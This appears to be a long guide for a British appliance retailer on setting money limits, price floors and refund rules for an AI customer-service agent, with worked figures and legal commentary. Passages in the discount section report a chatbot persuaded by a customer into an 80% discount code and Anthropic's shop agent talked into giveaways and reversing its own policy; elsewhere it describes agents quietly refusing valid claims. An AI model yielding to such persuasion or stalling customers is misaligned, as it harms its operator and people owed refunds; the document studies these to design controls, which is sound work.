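If the retailer will risk losing £10,000 and needs six hours to notice a flaw, the cap can be at most £1,667 an hour. Finance might round it down to £1,600, nearly twice the usual £830 or so. If evening traffic regularly reaches the cap, the retailer could raise it to £2,500, but only if it can notice flaws within four hours.

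The possible loss also depends on how payments restart after the agent reaches the cap. A flaw can use up the full £1,600 six times if payments resume automatically at the start of each hour, but only once if a person has to look at the recent payments before restarting the agent. The six-hour calculation is still necessary for a flaw that pays the wrong people at the ordinary rate, because such a flaw never reaches the cap and would cost about £5,000 before anyone noticed.

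IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to the base salaries plus a margin. The system blocks any transfer over the ceiling, whether faulty reasoning or a malicious instruction caused it. Payroll is an easy case because the company knows roughly what the total should be. The retailer can only estimate its refunds from past weeks, so it needs a wider margin and will get more false alarms.

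### Caps per customer, per hour and per cause

Customers can get around a limit on each payment by splitting a claim. A single request for £500 back on a fridge would go to the refunds manager. But the customer could instead make four separate requests for £125, citing a dented door, a missing shelf, the noise and the seal. The agent could approve all four without exceeding its limit. ITWeb warns that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss, and recommends that controls account for cumulative activity.

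So the £133 cap should apply to everything the agent pays one customer over, say, 90 days, which would send the fridge claim to a person at the second request. Some honest customers will reach the cap too, such as someone who returns a £90 vacuum cleaner in March and a £60 toaster oven in April. They will have to wait for a review, which is tolerable if the queue is short.

A cap per customer would not stop 50 accounts from claiming £130 each and receiving £6,500 in total, whether the accounts belong to one fraudster or to 50 people who read the same forum post. The hourly cap would slow these claims only if they arrived close together.

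A cap per cause can limit some losses that the other two caps miss. The retailer groups refunds by reason, such as a missing parcel or damage in transit, and limits the total for each. Suppose missing parcels normally account for £60 an hour. If a flaw multiplied this by ten, the agent's overall payments would rise from about £830 to £1,370 an hour, still below the £1,600 cap. A separate cap of £200 an hour on missing parcels would stop the payments after 20 minutes. The retailer should group refunds using order and courier records where possible. If the agent picks the reason from what the customer types, a persuasive customer can get a claim moved to a category that is still below its cap.

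| Cap | Retailer's figure | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per customer | £133 in 90 days | One claim split into several | Many accounts acting together |
| Per hour | £1,600 | A flaw or attack that raises total payments sharply | Wrong payments at the ordinary rate |
| Per cause | £200 an hour for missing parcels | A flaw confined to one kind of claim | Claims spread over several reasons |

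A cap can also stop valid payments. If a courier's depot burns down, hundreds of customers will have a valid claim for a missing parcel on the same day. Someone in finance needs the authority to raise the cap for claims from the fire within the hour, or customers will have to wait for money they are owed. The retailer should also limit how many caps it adds. The FSB advises firms to balance how much their limits cover against the cost of monitoring them, and if a cap stops the agent every week for no good reason, staff will soon start raising it without checking.

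The same approach works for discounts, but with different inputs, because the loss depends on each product's margin. In each case, the software that makes the payment or issues the discount code has to keep the running totals, because an agent with access to only one conversation at a time can't.

### What the formula cannot price

The formula works for refunds because a wrong refund costs the retailer roughly the amount it paid. But some errors cost the business little and seriously harm someone else. Suppose the agent unlawfully discriminates in one of every 2,000 refusals, and the retailer pays £300 in compensation each time. The expected cost is 15p per refusal, far less than a £4 review. Under the formula, the agent could therefore refuse customers without review, even though no board could openly agree to break the law to save staff time.

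Raising the £300 figure doesn't solve the problem, because at any finite figure the calculation would still justify the discrimination if it saved enough reviews. Most people who suffer discrimination will also never claim compensation. Unlawful treatment and serious harm to individuals therefore belong outside the calculation, among the prohibited actions and reserved decisions. For this reason, the retailer's register reserves refund refusals and credit decisions at every amount, including £20.

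Boards sometimes try to express this as "zero appetite". Fair4All Finance notes that every responsible lender in theory has no appetite for fraud, although some fraud always occurs. It still sees value in the statement, because it pushes lenders to prevent and track fraud. For an AI system, the board should specify what it expects to be zero. The retailer can use software to stop its agent from ever refusing a refund by itself, but it can't guarantee that no customer will suffer an unlawful refusal, because the people who take over the decision can discriminate too.

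A reserved decision still needs to be measured. The FSB says that limits on risks such as damage to reputation should be measurable, even if that takes a qualitative assessment. The retailer could have someone outside the refunds team read 50 refusals a month and count the ones they would be unwilling to defend to the customer. The board can then set the number that triggers an investigation, without putting a price on the harm.

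IMDA reports that Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorts its agent's work without using monetary values. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, alone. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This method suits decisions that have no price, but the retailer also needs a monetary method to choose between £90 and £140 for a refund.

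### Who signs, and what they disagree about

The FSB expects a bank's board to approve the risk appetite statement, which the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help to develop. These three executives then translate the statement into limits. The heads of business lines are accountable for staying within them, and internal audit or another independent assessor reviews the whole arrangement. The FSB observes that boards that approve the statement tend to understand the firm's risk appetite better than boards that only receive it.

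An appliance retailer can do this without a chief risk officer. Its board can approve the monthly figure, the incident figure, the waiting time and the list of prohibitions. The finance director uses these to calculate the limits and caps, and signs them. The refunds manager then owns the refund limits from day to day. This role is similar to the named business owner ITWeb recommends, who understands the process and has the authority to approve the agent's boundaries and acceptable risks. Without such a person, according to ITWeb, the technology team assumes that the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business assumes that the technology prevents anything inappropriate.

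The people involved will want different limits. The head of sales wants a high refund limit because customers are leaving over slow refunds, while finance wants a low one because of the losses. The compliance officer cares less about the amount than about which decisions the agent makes, and may want to reserve so many of them that the project stops making financial sense. IMDA gives an example of what can happen if nobody settles such a dispute. A customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Two departments could easily create this conflict if each set up its own agent.

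Each side can use the formula to see what it needs to prove, although the formula won't settle the dispute. If sales says that delay drives customers away, it can put a figure on the harm and support it with evidence, such as how many customers who waited never ordered again. Finance supplies the cost of a review and the share of wrong payments it recovers. The two sides can then argue about whether a two-day wait does £5 of harm, rather than whether a £300 limit is reckless. The compliance officer should have the final say on what stays outside the formula, but not on the amounts inside it. Otherwise, the compliance officer could win every argument over a small purchase by raising the threat of a legal problem.

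The managing director has to settle the remaining disagreements within the tolerances the board approved, and only the board should be able to exceed them. The FSB allows a business line to take on more risk if the firm as a whole stays within its appetite, for example by transferring an unused part of another line's limit. If sales wants an extra £5,000 a month in tolerated losses for generous refunds, it could give up £5,000 of its tolerated losses on discount codes, since people tend to ask for less when it comes out of their own budget.

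Pay can undermine limits set this way. If the refunds manager's bonus depends on how quickly cases close, she has a reason to want a high limit, and she also decides how to report the errors. The FSB wants pay to fit the risk appetite, and it wants both the business line and someone independent of it to monitor limits. The retailer could let the refunds manager lower the limit at any time but require the finance director's signature to raise it.

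The board also needs to know when losses are approaching its figures. Fair4All Finance, summarising guidance from the Bank of England, recommends reporting triggers, typically marked red, amber or green, with an agreed plan for what to do when one is reached. With expected losses of £24,000 a month against a tolerance of £25,000, the retailer would be at amber from the first day, and ordinary variation would take losses over the tolerance in some months. The board should know this before launch, while it can still choose between a lower limit, a better system and a higher tolerance.

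## Discounts and prices

Finance sets the largest discount the retailer's agent may give, and must base it on each appliance's margin. The agent's reason for a discount also matters, because a discount for a scratched door raises fewer legal questions than one based on a guess about the customer's income.

### Four powers over a price

"Pricing" is too broad to be one row in the register, because an agent that talks to customers could have four separate powers over a price.

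**Quoting the list price** needs no limit, because the agent only repeats the price in the catalogue. The software should make the agent look up the price every time, since a figure from earlier in a long conversation may be out of date.

The agent can also **apply a published offer** without approval. If the retailer offers 10% off washing machines until Sunday, people there have already decided who qualifies, and software can check the dates and the machine's model. The agent shouldn't decide whether two offers can be combined or whether last week's offer still applies.

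**Inventing a discount** means reducing the price without a published offer, perhaps because the box is damaged or the customer has asked for a better deal. A business can let the AI do this up to a set limit, because the harm is a sum of money that finance can calculate beforehand. The sales manager decides on bigger reductions. Some businesses want their software to haggle. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes online sellers that use a negotiating chatbot called Nibble.

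**Setting a price for one person** means basing it on data or guesses about the buyer, such as her postcode, her phone or how badly she needs a fridge. The retailer should prohibit this. The customer sees only her own price, so she has no way to contest it, and a growing number of laws restrict the practice. The agent also doesn't need this power. If the sales manager wants to give pensioners 5% off, she can publish the offer and let the agent apply it.

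An invented discount also gives one person a lower price, so the list has to distinguish it from personalized pricing by the reason for the reduction. A dented door is a fact about the sale, but the agent may not base a price on facts about the customer, such as that she has just been paid.

### Chatbots that gave discounts away

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, he wrote that a customer had persuaded his website's chatbot to offer 25% off, negotiated it up to 80%, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. The owner expected to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone. When he tried to cancel, the customer gave him three days to honour the order or face a small claims case. This is the owner's account, and neither the newspaper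 nor later commentators claim to have verified it.

The owner said the chatbot was meant to answer questions overnight, and that it had done so for over six months without trouble. The customer spent about an hour with it. He got it to work out percentages on an imaginary order, and it then produced a discount code.

Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary that relies on the same posts, gives the outcome. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. Neither account reports that the customer went to court. (Whether the promise bound the shop is a question of contract law.)

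If the account is accurate, the chatbot had no power to create a discount, and the software correctly refused the code. But the chatbot could still write an offer of 80% off, and the order form took a deposit from someone who believed it or claimed to. The appliance retailer should block any reply containing a code or percentage that its discount system did not issue. It should also hold any order whose comments mention a discount until a clerk has read them.

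Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is better evidence, because the people who ran the experiment published what happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff, over Slack. Willison's blog post on the experiment, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which included an order to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

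In June 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent running a shop had lost money. Staff talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from selling cubes for less than it had paid.

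For the later phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the team switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave the agent customer records, better web search and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second AI agent as its manager. After this manager was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

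The team made these changes in overlapping stages, and staff were also tiring of asking for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The manager probably contributed little. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and while discounts fell, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the checking procedures and the tools.

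A second agent is therefore a poor substitute for the sales manager, and a limit that covers only discounts may lead the agent to give overly generous refunds and credits instead. Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the retailer doesn't have to rely on that to protect its margins if software outside the model enforces the price.

### A floor on the final price

Suppose a washing machine costs the retailer £380 and sells for £500, leaving a margin of £120. A published offer of 10% off cuts the price to £450 and the margin to £70. The customer then complains about a slow delivery date, and the agent takes another 15%, or £67.50, off the reduced price. She pays £382.50, and the retailer earns £2.50.

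Neither discount broke a rule that no discount may exceed 15%, because such a rule does not limit the total. The retailer could cap the total percentage instead. A 15% cap would leave the retailer £45 on this washing machine, but it would allow a £35 loss on a £500 television that cost the retailer £460. The limit should apply to the final price, because that determines how much money is left after every reduction.

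Let $p$ be the final price, $c$ the cost of supplying the item, $f$ the share of the price that goes on card fees, and $m$ the least the retailer wants to earn on a sale. Then the agent may sell only if

$$(1-f)\,p - c \ge m, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p \ge \frac{c+m}{1-f}.$$

With card fees of 2% and a minimum of £40, the floor for the washing machine is £420 ÷ 0.98, or about £429. The published offer is fine at £450. The agent can then take off another £21 for the slow delivery, but not £67.50. For the television the floor comes out at £510, above the list price, so the agent can't discount it at all. (Finance may also want to ask why it sells for £500.)

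These figures exclude VAT, Britain's sales tax, which adds 20% to the price of appliances. The website price includes VAT, so it could easily be compared with the £429 floor by mistake. The agent could then sell the washing machine for £429 including VAT, leaving the retailer with £357.50 before card fees, which is less than the machine cost.

The floor has to take into account everything the customer gets. Free installation that costs the retailer £30 is a £30 discount, and so is a £30 store credit a week later. If the software checks the sale against the floor only at checkout, the agent can still give the margin away afterwards, much as happened at Anthropic's shop.

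A floor doesn't limit how many discounts the agent gives, so the retailer still needs its limit of one code per customer per year and a cap on total discounts, like the one on refunds.

It's also better if the agent doesn't know the floor. Anthropic's agent needed to see costs because it set the prices, but the retailer's agent can send a proposed price to the pricing software and get back only "allowed" or "not allowed". Then no customer can talk it into revealing the floor. A patient customer could still find the floor by asking for £440, then £410, then £425. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to find it to the nearest pound within a £120 range. The software should therefore check only one proposal per customer for each item, and send further haggling to the sales team.

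### Clearance stock and price matching

The formula gives the wrong answer for stock the retailer can't sell at a normal price. Say it has eight dishwashers of a discontinued model, which cost £380 each, and nobody wants one at £429. A trade buyer has offered £250 each. The £380 is irrelevant because the retailer has already spent it. The floor should start from the £250 it could get instead. If selling to a member of the public adds £25 for packing and delivery, the floor is £275 ÷ 0.98, or about £281. A sale at £300 leaves the retailer £19 better off than the trade buyer's offer would, even though it looks like a heavy loss in the accounts.

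Classifying an item as clearance stock should be a reserved decision. If the agent could make it, a customer could lower the price floor by £148 just by persuading the agent that a machine was last year's model.

The £429 floor can also block price matches that would be profitable. Suppose a competitor sells the £500 washing machine for £410. Matching that price would earn the retailer £21.80 after card fees, and refusing would probably earn it nothing. The £40 minimum is meant to stop the agent giving discounts to people who would have paid more, and a customer with a real offer of £410 is unlikely to be one of them. So the retailer can use a second floor for matches, at the break-even price of £380 ÷ 0.98, or about £388. Requests for a lower price go to the sales manager, who might agree to one for a landlord fitting out six flats.

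The lower floor is safe only if software confirms the competitor's price, because screenshots are easy to fake. The software should look up the same model at an approved list of shops, check that it is in stock, and add the delivery charge. The floor also protects the retailer if the competitor's software is matching prices too, since two programs that each undercut the other by £1 could otherwise keep cutting prices all night.

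If the retailer has publicly promised to match prices, the AI system should not automatically refuse a price below the floor. The customer may be entitled to that price even when the retailer loses money on the sale, so a person has to review the claim.

### For and against personal discounts

Some personal discounts leave customers better off. Suppose 100 people want the £500 washing machine, of whom 60 would pay £500 and 40 would pay at most £450. Leaving card fees aside, charging everyone £500 makes a profit of 60 × £120, or £7,200, while charging everyone £450 makes 100 × £70, or £7,000. The retailer chooses £500, and 40 people don't buy the machine. If it could identify those 40 and offer each of them £50 off, it would make £10,000 and nobody would pay more than before.

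The result changes if 50 of the 100 would pay £500. A single price of £450 then earns £7,000, while a single price of £500 earns £6,000, so the retailer charges everyone £450. With personal prices, it charges those 50 people £500 and the rest £450, and earns £9,500. The 50 pay £50 more than they would under a single price, although the retailer can truthfully say that it offers personal discounts.

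Whether customers gain therefore depends on the single price they would otherwise have paid, which outsiders can't observe. This point is mostly missing from the public debate. According to Gizmodo, retailers say they often use personal data to lower prices. *Governor Hochul*, a Bronx Times piece by the sponsors of a New York bill against the practice, cites an 84% rise in profits when the jobs site ZipRecruiter used data about its customers to set prices. But profits rise in both versions of the washing machine example, so higher profits can't show that customers lost.

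The best-known price comparison has a similar gap, because it shows that people paid different prices without knowing it, but not that personal data determined who paid more. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports and two partners had nearly 400 people shop for the same groceries at the same time through the delivery platform Instacart, and prices for some products differed by as much as 23% (Consumer Reports, 2026). IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) adds that 74% of items had at least two prices, and that Instacart called the differences negligible and attributed them to randomised tests. Instacart has since ended the programme.

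A retailer can get much of the benefit of individual prices without guessing what each customer would pay. If it announces a sale for one weekend in March, some of the people who would pay only £450 for a washing machine will wait for it, and those who need one today will pay £500. Every customer can see the rule and decide whether to wait. Individual prices don't always hurt customers, so this is a better argument for prohibiting them than claiming that they do.

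### What the law requires

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making has personalised the price. It doesn't ban the practice. The duty doesn't cover prices that change with demand for everyone, often called dynamic pricing. Britain left the EU before the rule took effect and did not copy it, so more general laws apply to British retailers: the ban on misleading commercial practices, data protection law, and the Equality Act 2010.

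American rules vary by state and city, and several are new. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 and has survived a free speech challenge. According to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026), a company that sets prices with an algorithm using consumers' personal data must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" or risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* points out that the state doesn't have to prove anyone was harmed. However, the attorney general must first give the company a chance to correct the violation, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026). Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing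 Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) distinguishes pricing based on personal data from pricing based on general demand, supply or stock.

Some US states have gone further and banned personalised pricing, which American lawmakers call surveillance pricing. Maryland's ban has applied to large grocery stores and food delivery services since 1 October 2026. The law confusingly calls a personalised price "dynamic pricing", according to National Law Review's *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026). New Jersey's ban, which covers groceries, starts in August 2027. Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* describes it as the first state law of this kind that lets consumers sue. California's legislature ran out of time to pass a ban in August 2026.

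An appliance seller has more reason to watch New York, where the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026. *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk* (Kallen, Auty and Sebastian, 2026) describes the act as the first ban that would cover the whole economy. The governor had not signed it by 19 November (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The Business Council of New York State argues that the wording would stop companies from giving certain customers discounts, but the attorney general's office disputes that reading. The council was still urging a veto on 1 December (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*).

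New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November 2026, to take effect a year after the mayor signs it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that it covers any business selling to consumers in the city, whatever its size or location. A shop may still give discounts through a loyalty scheme that customers knowingly join, or to groups such as teachers or veterans if customers identify themselves as members. It may also base a discount on a customer's purchases from that shop, but not if it combines them with browsing data or any other information it holds about the customer. Customers can ask what personal data went into a price and how the business used it.

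A haggling agent could fall under this law by accident. If it reads a customer's account and past messages before deciding what to offer, an algorithm is using personal data to give different people different prices, which is close to the law's definition. No court has yet decided whether the law covers such agents. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) advises companies with customers in the city to list their pricing models that use personal data and their customer-service chatbots. The retailer's decision register already contains most of this information.

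The retailer's list should define a discount as a reduction from the price its website shows to everyone. Consumer Reports criticises Maryland's ban for applying only to higher prices without setting a standard price, which lets a shop present any price as a discount.

### Stand-ins for protected traits

Many businesses would add a rule barring the system from using ethnicity, sex, religion or disability to set a price. The rule is necessary, but other data can carry the same information.

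Suppose the retailer's software offers discounts to people it predicts will leave without buying, and it has no data on anyone's ethnicity. The retailer has 1,000 customers in each of two postcodes. In the first, 80% belong to an ethnic minority, and in the second, 20% do. The software's data shows that people in the first postcode tend to buy anyway, perhaps because they have fewer shops nearby, so it offers a discount to 30% of them and to 60% of people in the second. If minority customers and others in the same postcode are equally likely to get an offer, 36% of all minority customers get one, compared with 54% of the others.

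Deleting the postcode may not help, because the delivery charge or the distance to the nearest depot can reveal much the same information. Some companies already hold far more detailed data. Consumer Reports found that the American supermarket chain Kroger kept profiles with inferences about shoppers' income, education and gender, and one shopper's profile was 62 pages long.

In Britain, the Equality Act can make such a pattern unlawful even if nobody intended it. A rule that looks neutral is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the business can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A business would find it hard to defend earning more from people with fewer shops nearby as a legitimate aim.

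A language model makes the problem worse, because its input includes names, spelling and remarks about family or church. Telling it to ignore ethnicity doesn't remove them. It is safer to list the facts that may affect a discount and exclude everything else. For the retailer, these could be the product, its condition, current published offers, a confirmed competitor's price, and whether the customer has used this year's code. The pricing software would calculate the discount from those facts alone.

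The agent could still treat people differently by mentioning the damaged-box discount to only some customers. The retailer can check for this by running pairs of test conversations that are identical except for the customer's name or address, then comparing how often each version gets an offer. With 200 conversations in each group and offers in about half of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points. Distinguishing a five-point gap from chance takes about 800 conversations in each group, which is practical when software plays the customers.

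## Refunds, compensation and complaints

A retailer can find the loss from an excessive discount in its accounts, but a wrongly refused refund makes those accounts look healthier because the retailer keeps money it owes. Limits on AI agents mostly restrict what they can pay, like the retailer's £133 limit on refunds, so they don't prevent wrongful refusals.

Suppose 550 of the 600 daily requests are valid, and the agent wrongly refuses 2% of them. Eleven customers a day then lose an average of £40 each, or £13,200 over 30 days. Finance sees only that refunds cost about 2% less than last month, and may attribute the saving to the new system. If one in five of those customers complains, the only sign of the problem is about two complaints a day among hundreds of messages.

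The retailer's register therefore allows only a person to refuse a request, whatever the amount. But that person also has to know what the customer is owed, and the retailer's returns policy covers only part of that.

### Statutory, contractual and goodwill refunds

A statutory refund is one the law requires, whatever the shop's policy. In Britain, people who buy online can cancel most orders within a 14-day cooling-off period, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives them remedies for faulty goods. The retailer also bears the risk of loss until the goods reach the customer, so it owes a refund if the courier loses the parcel. The agent can pay such claims up to its limit if the order and courier records support them. A person should decide whether to refuse a claim, whether the customer misused the item, and how much to deduct for use where the law allows it.

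A contractual refund comes from the retailer's own promise. The law doesn't require the retailer to take back an unwanted toaster on day 25, but the retailer's published policy gives customers 30 days. Business Companion's *Selling and supplying goods*, a trading standards guide for businesses, says customers can expect a trader to honour such a promise even if the trader considers it goodwill. (This edition covers Scotland, but the remedies for faulty goods are essentially the same across the UK.) These refunds suit an agent because software can check the dates and the warehouse scan.

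A goodwill payment is money the retailer doesn't owe, such as £20 for a customer who waited in all day for a late delivery. The register reserves these payments, but the refunds manager could let the agent pay a fixed sum in a common case, such as £10 whenever the driver misses the agreed slot by more than three hours.

The agent should consider the three in that order. If it starts with the returns policy, it may reject a request as too late without checking the customer's statutory rights. If it starts with goodwill, it might offer £50 to a customer who is entitled to £340, and she might accept it without realising she is owed more.

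### A freezer that fails in the fourth month

Say the retailer delivers a £340 fridge-freezer on 3 March. On 15 June, 104 days later, the customer writes, "The freezer's packed in and I want my money back." The retailer's policy allows returns for 30 days and refers customers with later faults to the manufacturer, which gives a one-year guarantee. An agent given only the policy would tell her that she is too late and should phone the manufacturer.

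She is too late for an immediate refund, because the right to reject faulty goods outright usually lasts 30 days. But the retailer still owes her a free repair or replacement, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to her. Her contract is with the retailer, which can't use a manufacturer's guarantee as a reason to turn her away, according to Business Companion. The law also presumes that a fault that appears within six months was there at delivery, unless the retailer proves otherwise or the presumption doesn't fit the circumstances. So the agent should have offered her an engineer's visit.

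Suppose an engineer repairs the freezer on 22 June and it fails again on 10 July. The retailer has had its one attempt at a repair, so the customer can reject the freezer and get the full £340 back, with no deduction for use because six months haven't passed. The retailer must refund her without undue delay, and within 14 days of agreeing that she is entitled to the money. It must use the method she paid with unless she expressly agrees to another. It must also pay the reasonable cost of collecting the freezer. Under the returns policy, however, her claim looks even weaker in July than it did in June.

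A never list based only on the policy would not protect the customer, even if it sent her case to a person. The agent would pass it on as a refund "outside the policy", and the refunds manager would see a £340 goodwill request, which she might refuse because she had already spent that month's goodwill budget. The register needs a separate row for faulty goods, and the manager needs to see the delivery date, the earlier repair and the customer's legal remedy alongside the policy.

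The delivery date alone does not always determine when the 30 days end. If the retailer has agreed to install an appliance, the period starts only after it has told the customer that the installation is complete. The period pauses while the customer waits for a repair or replacement. If she reports a fault on day 25, asks for a repair and gets the appliance back on day 35, she can still reject it until about day 42 if the fault remains. Software that compares only the delivery date with today's date would treat a rejection on day 42 as 12 days late.

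After six months the customer generally has to prove that the fault was there at delivery, and the retailer can reduce a refund to reflect her use of the freezer. She can still claim in court, and Which?'s *Consumer Rights Act 2015* gives the time limit as six years in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and five in Scotland. It adds that this doesn't mean every product has to last six years. How long a £340 freezer ought to last is a matter of judgement, so the agent shouldn't decide it.

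### Why a rule against refusing is hard to write

"Never pay over £133" is easy to enforce because the agent has to make a tool call to pay a refund, and software can check the amount in that call. "Never refuse a statutory claim alone" is harder to enforce because the agent can refuse without making a tool call, so the software has no call to check. Someone also has to recognise that the customer is making a statutory claim. She doesn't have to mention the Act or use the word "reject", as long as her meaning is clear enough for the retailer to understand.

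An agent can also refuse a refund without saying so. It might offer store credit, although a customer entitled to a refund doesn't have to accept a credit note. It might insist on a receipt, although a bank statement will do, or keep asking for photographs until the customer gives up.

It might also ask her to prove her claim when the retailer has to disprove it. Trading Standards Wales describes a customer whose dining table cracked after four months. The trader suspected misuse and asked him to get an independent report. But the trader had to prove misuse, because the fault appeared within six months and the customer wanted a repair. If the retailer's agent made the same request, its records would show an open case waiting for the customer to reply.

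If the retailer restricts how the agent may close a claim, it doesn't have to recognise every form of refusal. The entry on the never list could read: "The agent may close a claim only if the customer receives what she asked for, accepts a free repair or replacement, or withdraws the claim in her own words. It passes every other claim to a person." The agent can then offer the freezer's owner an engineer, but can't insist on one if she keeps asking for a refund. A claim that exceeds a payment limit or cap should also go to a person and not count as refused.

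The retailer can check for abandoned claims by counting. If 600 claims arrive and the agent settles 530 and passes on 55, 15 are unaccounted for. Some of those customers will not have replied yet. A clerk can read the conversations that have been silent for two days to find out whether the others gave up.

Under this rule, people without a valid claim also get a human reviewer. *How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?* (2026), from Western Australia's consumer agency, Consumer Protection WA, describes someone who dropped a phone into the sea and complained after an AI system wrongly told them they had a right to a replacement. The retailer can expect similar claims in fluent legal language. A clerk could reject most of them in a minute, and that time is worth spending to protect the freezer's owner, who may not know that she has any rights.

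### What the regulators expect

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer and competition law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

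The CMA's guidance on AI agents includes the example of an agent that processes refunds. The business should take into account customers' statutory rights as well as its own terms when it designs and trains the agent. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions or workflow. *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, notes that the guidance isn't legally binding but indicates what the CMA will expect when it enforces the law.

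The retailer's rule that a person must approve each refusal is stricter than the guidance. The guidance asks for "a human in the loop", which could mean approving each one, but in its refund example the human reviews exchanges regularly instead. With a weekly review, the agent could wrongly refuse 77 customers, at eleven a day, before anyone read the conversations. The retailer could write to them afterwards, but some would already have paid for a repair or bought another freezer. The stricter rule takes about four hours of reviewing a day, which the retailer can manage at least until it has measured the agent's errors.

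The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) takes a similar position on responsibility. Its *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that chatbots may not consistently give customers accurate information about their consumer guarantees, the rights that Australian law attaches to every purchase. It also reports that a Treasury review found no evidence that existing company liability rules were unsuitable for AI.

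Businesses were refusing valid claims long before they had AI agents. The ACCC received over 38,000 reports about consumer guarantees in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to its *Rising contacts raise concerns about electronics and whitegoods sector compliance*. More than 3,000 were about businesses telling customers that they had no remedy or had to deal with the manufacturer. In one case, a business asked a customer to pay for repairs to an expensive fridge because a part had failed after the two-year warranty, although the statutory guarantees can last longer than a warranty. These reports come only from people who contacted a regulator, so they can't show how often businesses wrongly refuse claims or whether AI makes this more common. They suggest that handing refusals to staff will achieve little if the staff work from the same incomplete policy as the AI.

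The Australian government plans to make it illegal for a business to withhold a remedy it owes under the guarantees. Until now, the ACCC has mainly been able to act against businesses that misled customers about their rights. Penalties for the refusal itself would make a wrongful refusal directly costly to the business as well as to the customer.

Inside Retail, an Australian trade publication, goes much further than either regulator, suggesting that retailers may need to require a person to take over anything involving refunds or consumer guarantees. Staff would then have to go back to reviewing every request, and customers with undisputed claims would have to wait. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) found that businesses already use agents to process refunds within tight limits, and that agents commonly escalate cases to people. Letting the agent pay claims on its own but requiring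 a person's approval to refuse them fits that practice.

### Refund fraud, and honest customers who look like fraudsters

Some claims are dishonest. People report that a delivered parcel never arrived, return an old toaster in the new one's box, or send an edited photo of a dent. An agent that can pay but not refuse is an obvious target for such claims. The limits and caps on payments prevent part of the loss, and many retailers also use a fraud score, a model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be false.

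It is tempting to let the agent refuse any claim with a high score. Suppose 3% of the 600 daily requests are fraudulent, and the score flags 80% of those but also 5% of honest claims. It flags about 14 of the 18 dishonest customers and 29 of the 582 honest ones, so two in every three people it flags are honest. In general, if a share $f$ of claims is fraudulent, the score flags a share $d$ of fraudulent claims and a share $w$ of honest ones, then the honest share of all flagged claims is

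$$\frac{w(1-f)}{w(1-f)+df}.$$

If fraud falls to 1% and the score performs equally well, the honest share rises from 67% to 86%.

At £40 a claim, refusing everyone the score flags would withhold about £580 a day from fraudsters and £1,160 from honest customers. The accounts would show a saving of £1,740 a day. The supplier could truthfully report that its score catches 80% of fraud, and the finance director might never learn that most of the saving came from honest customers.

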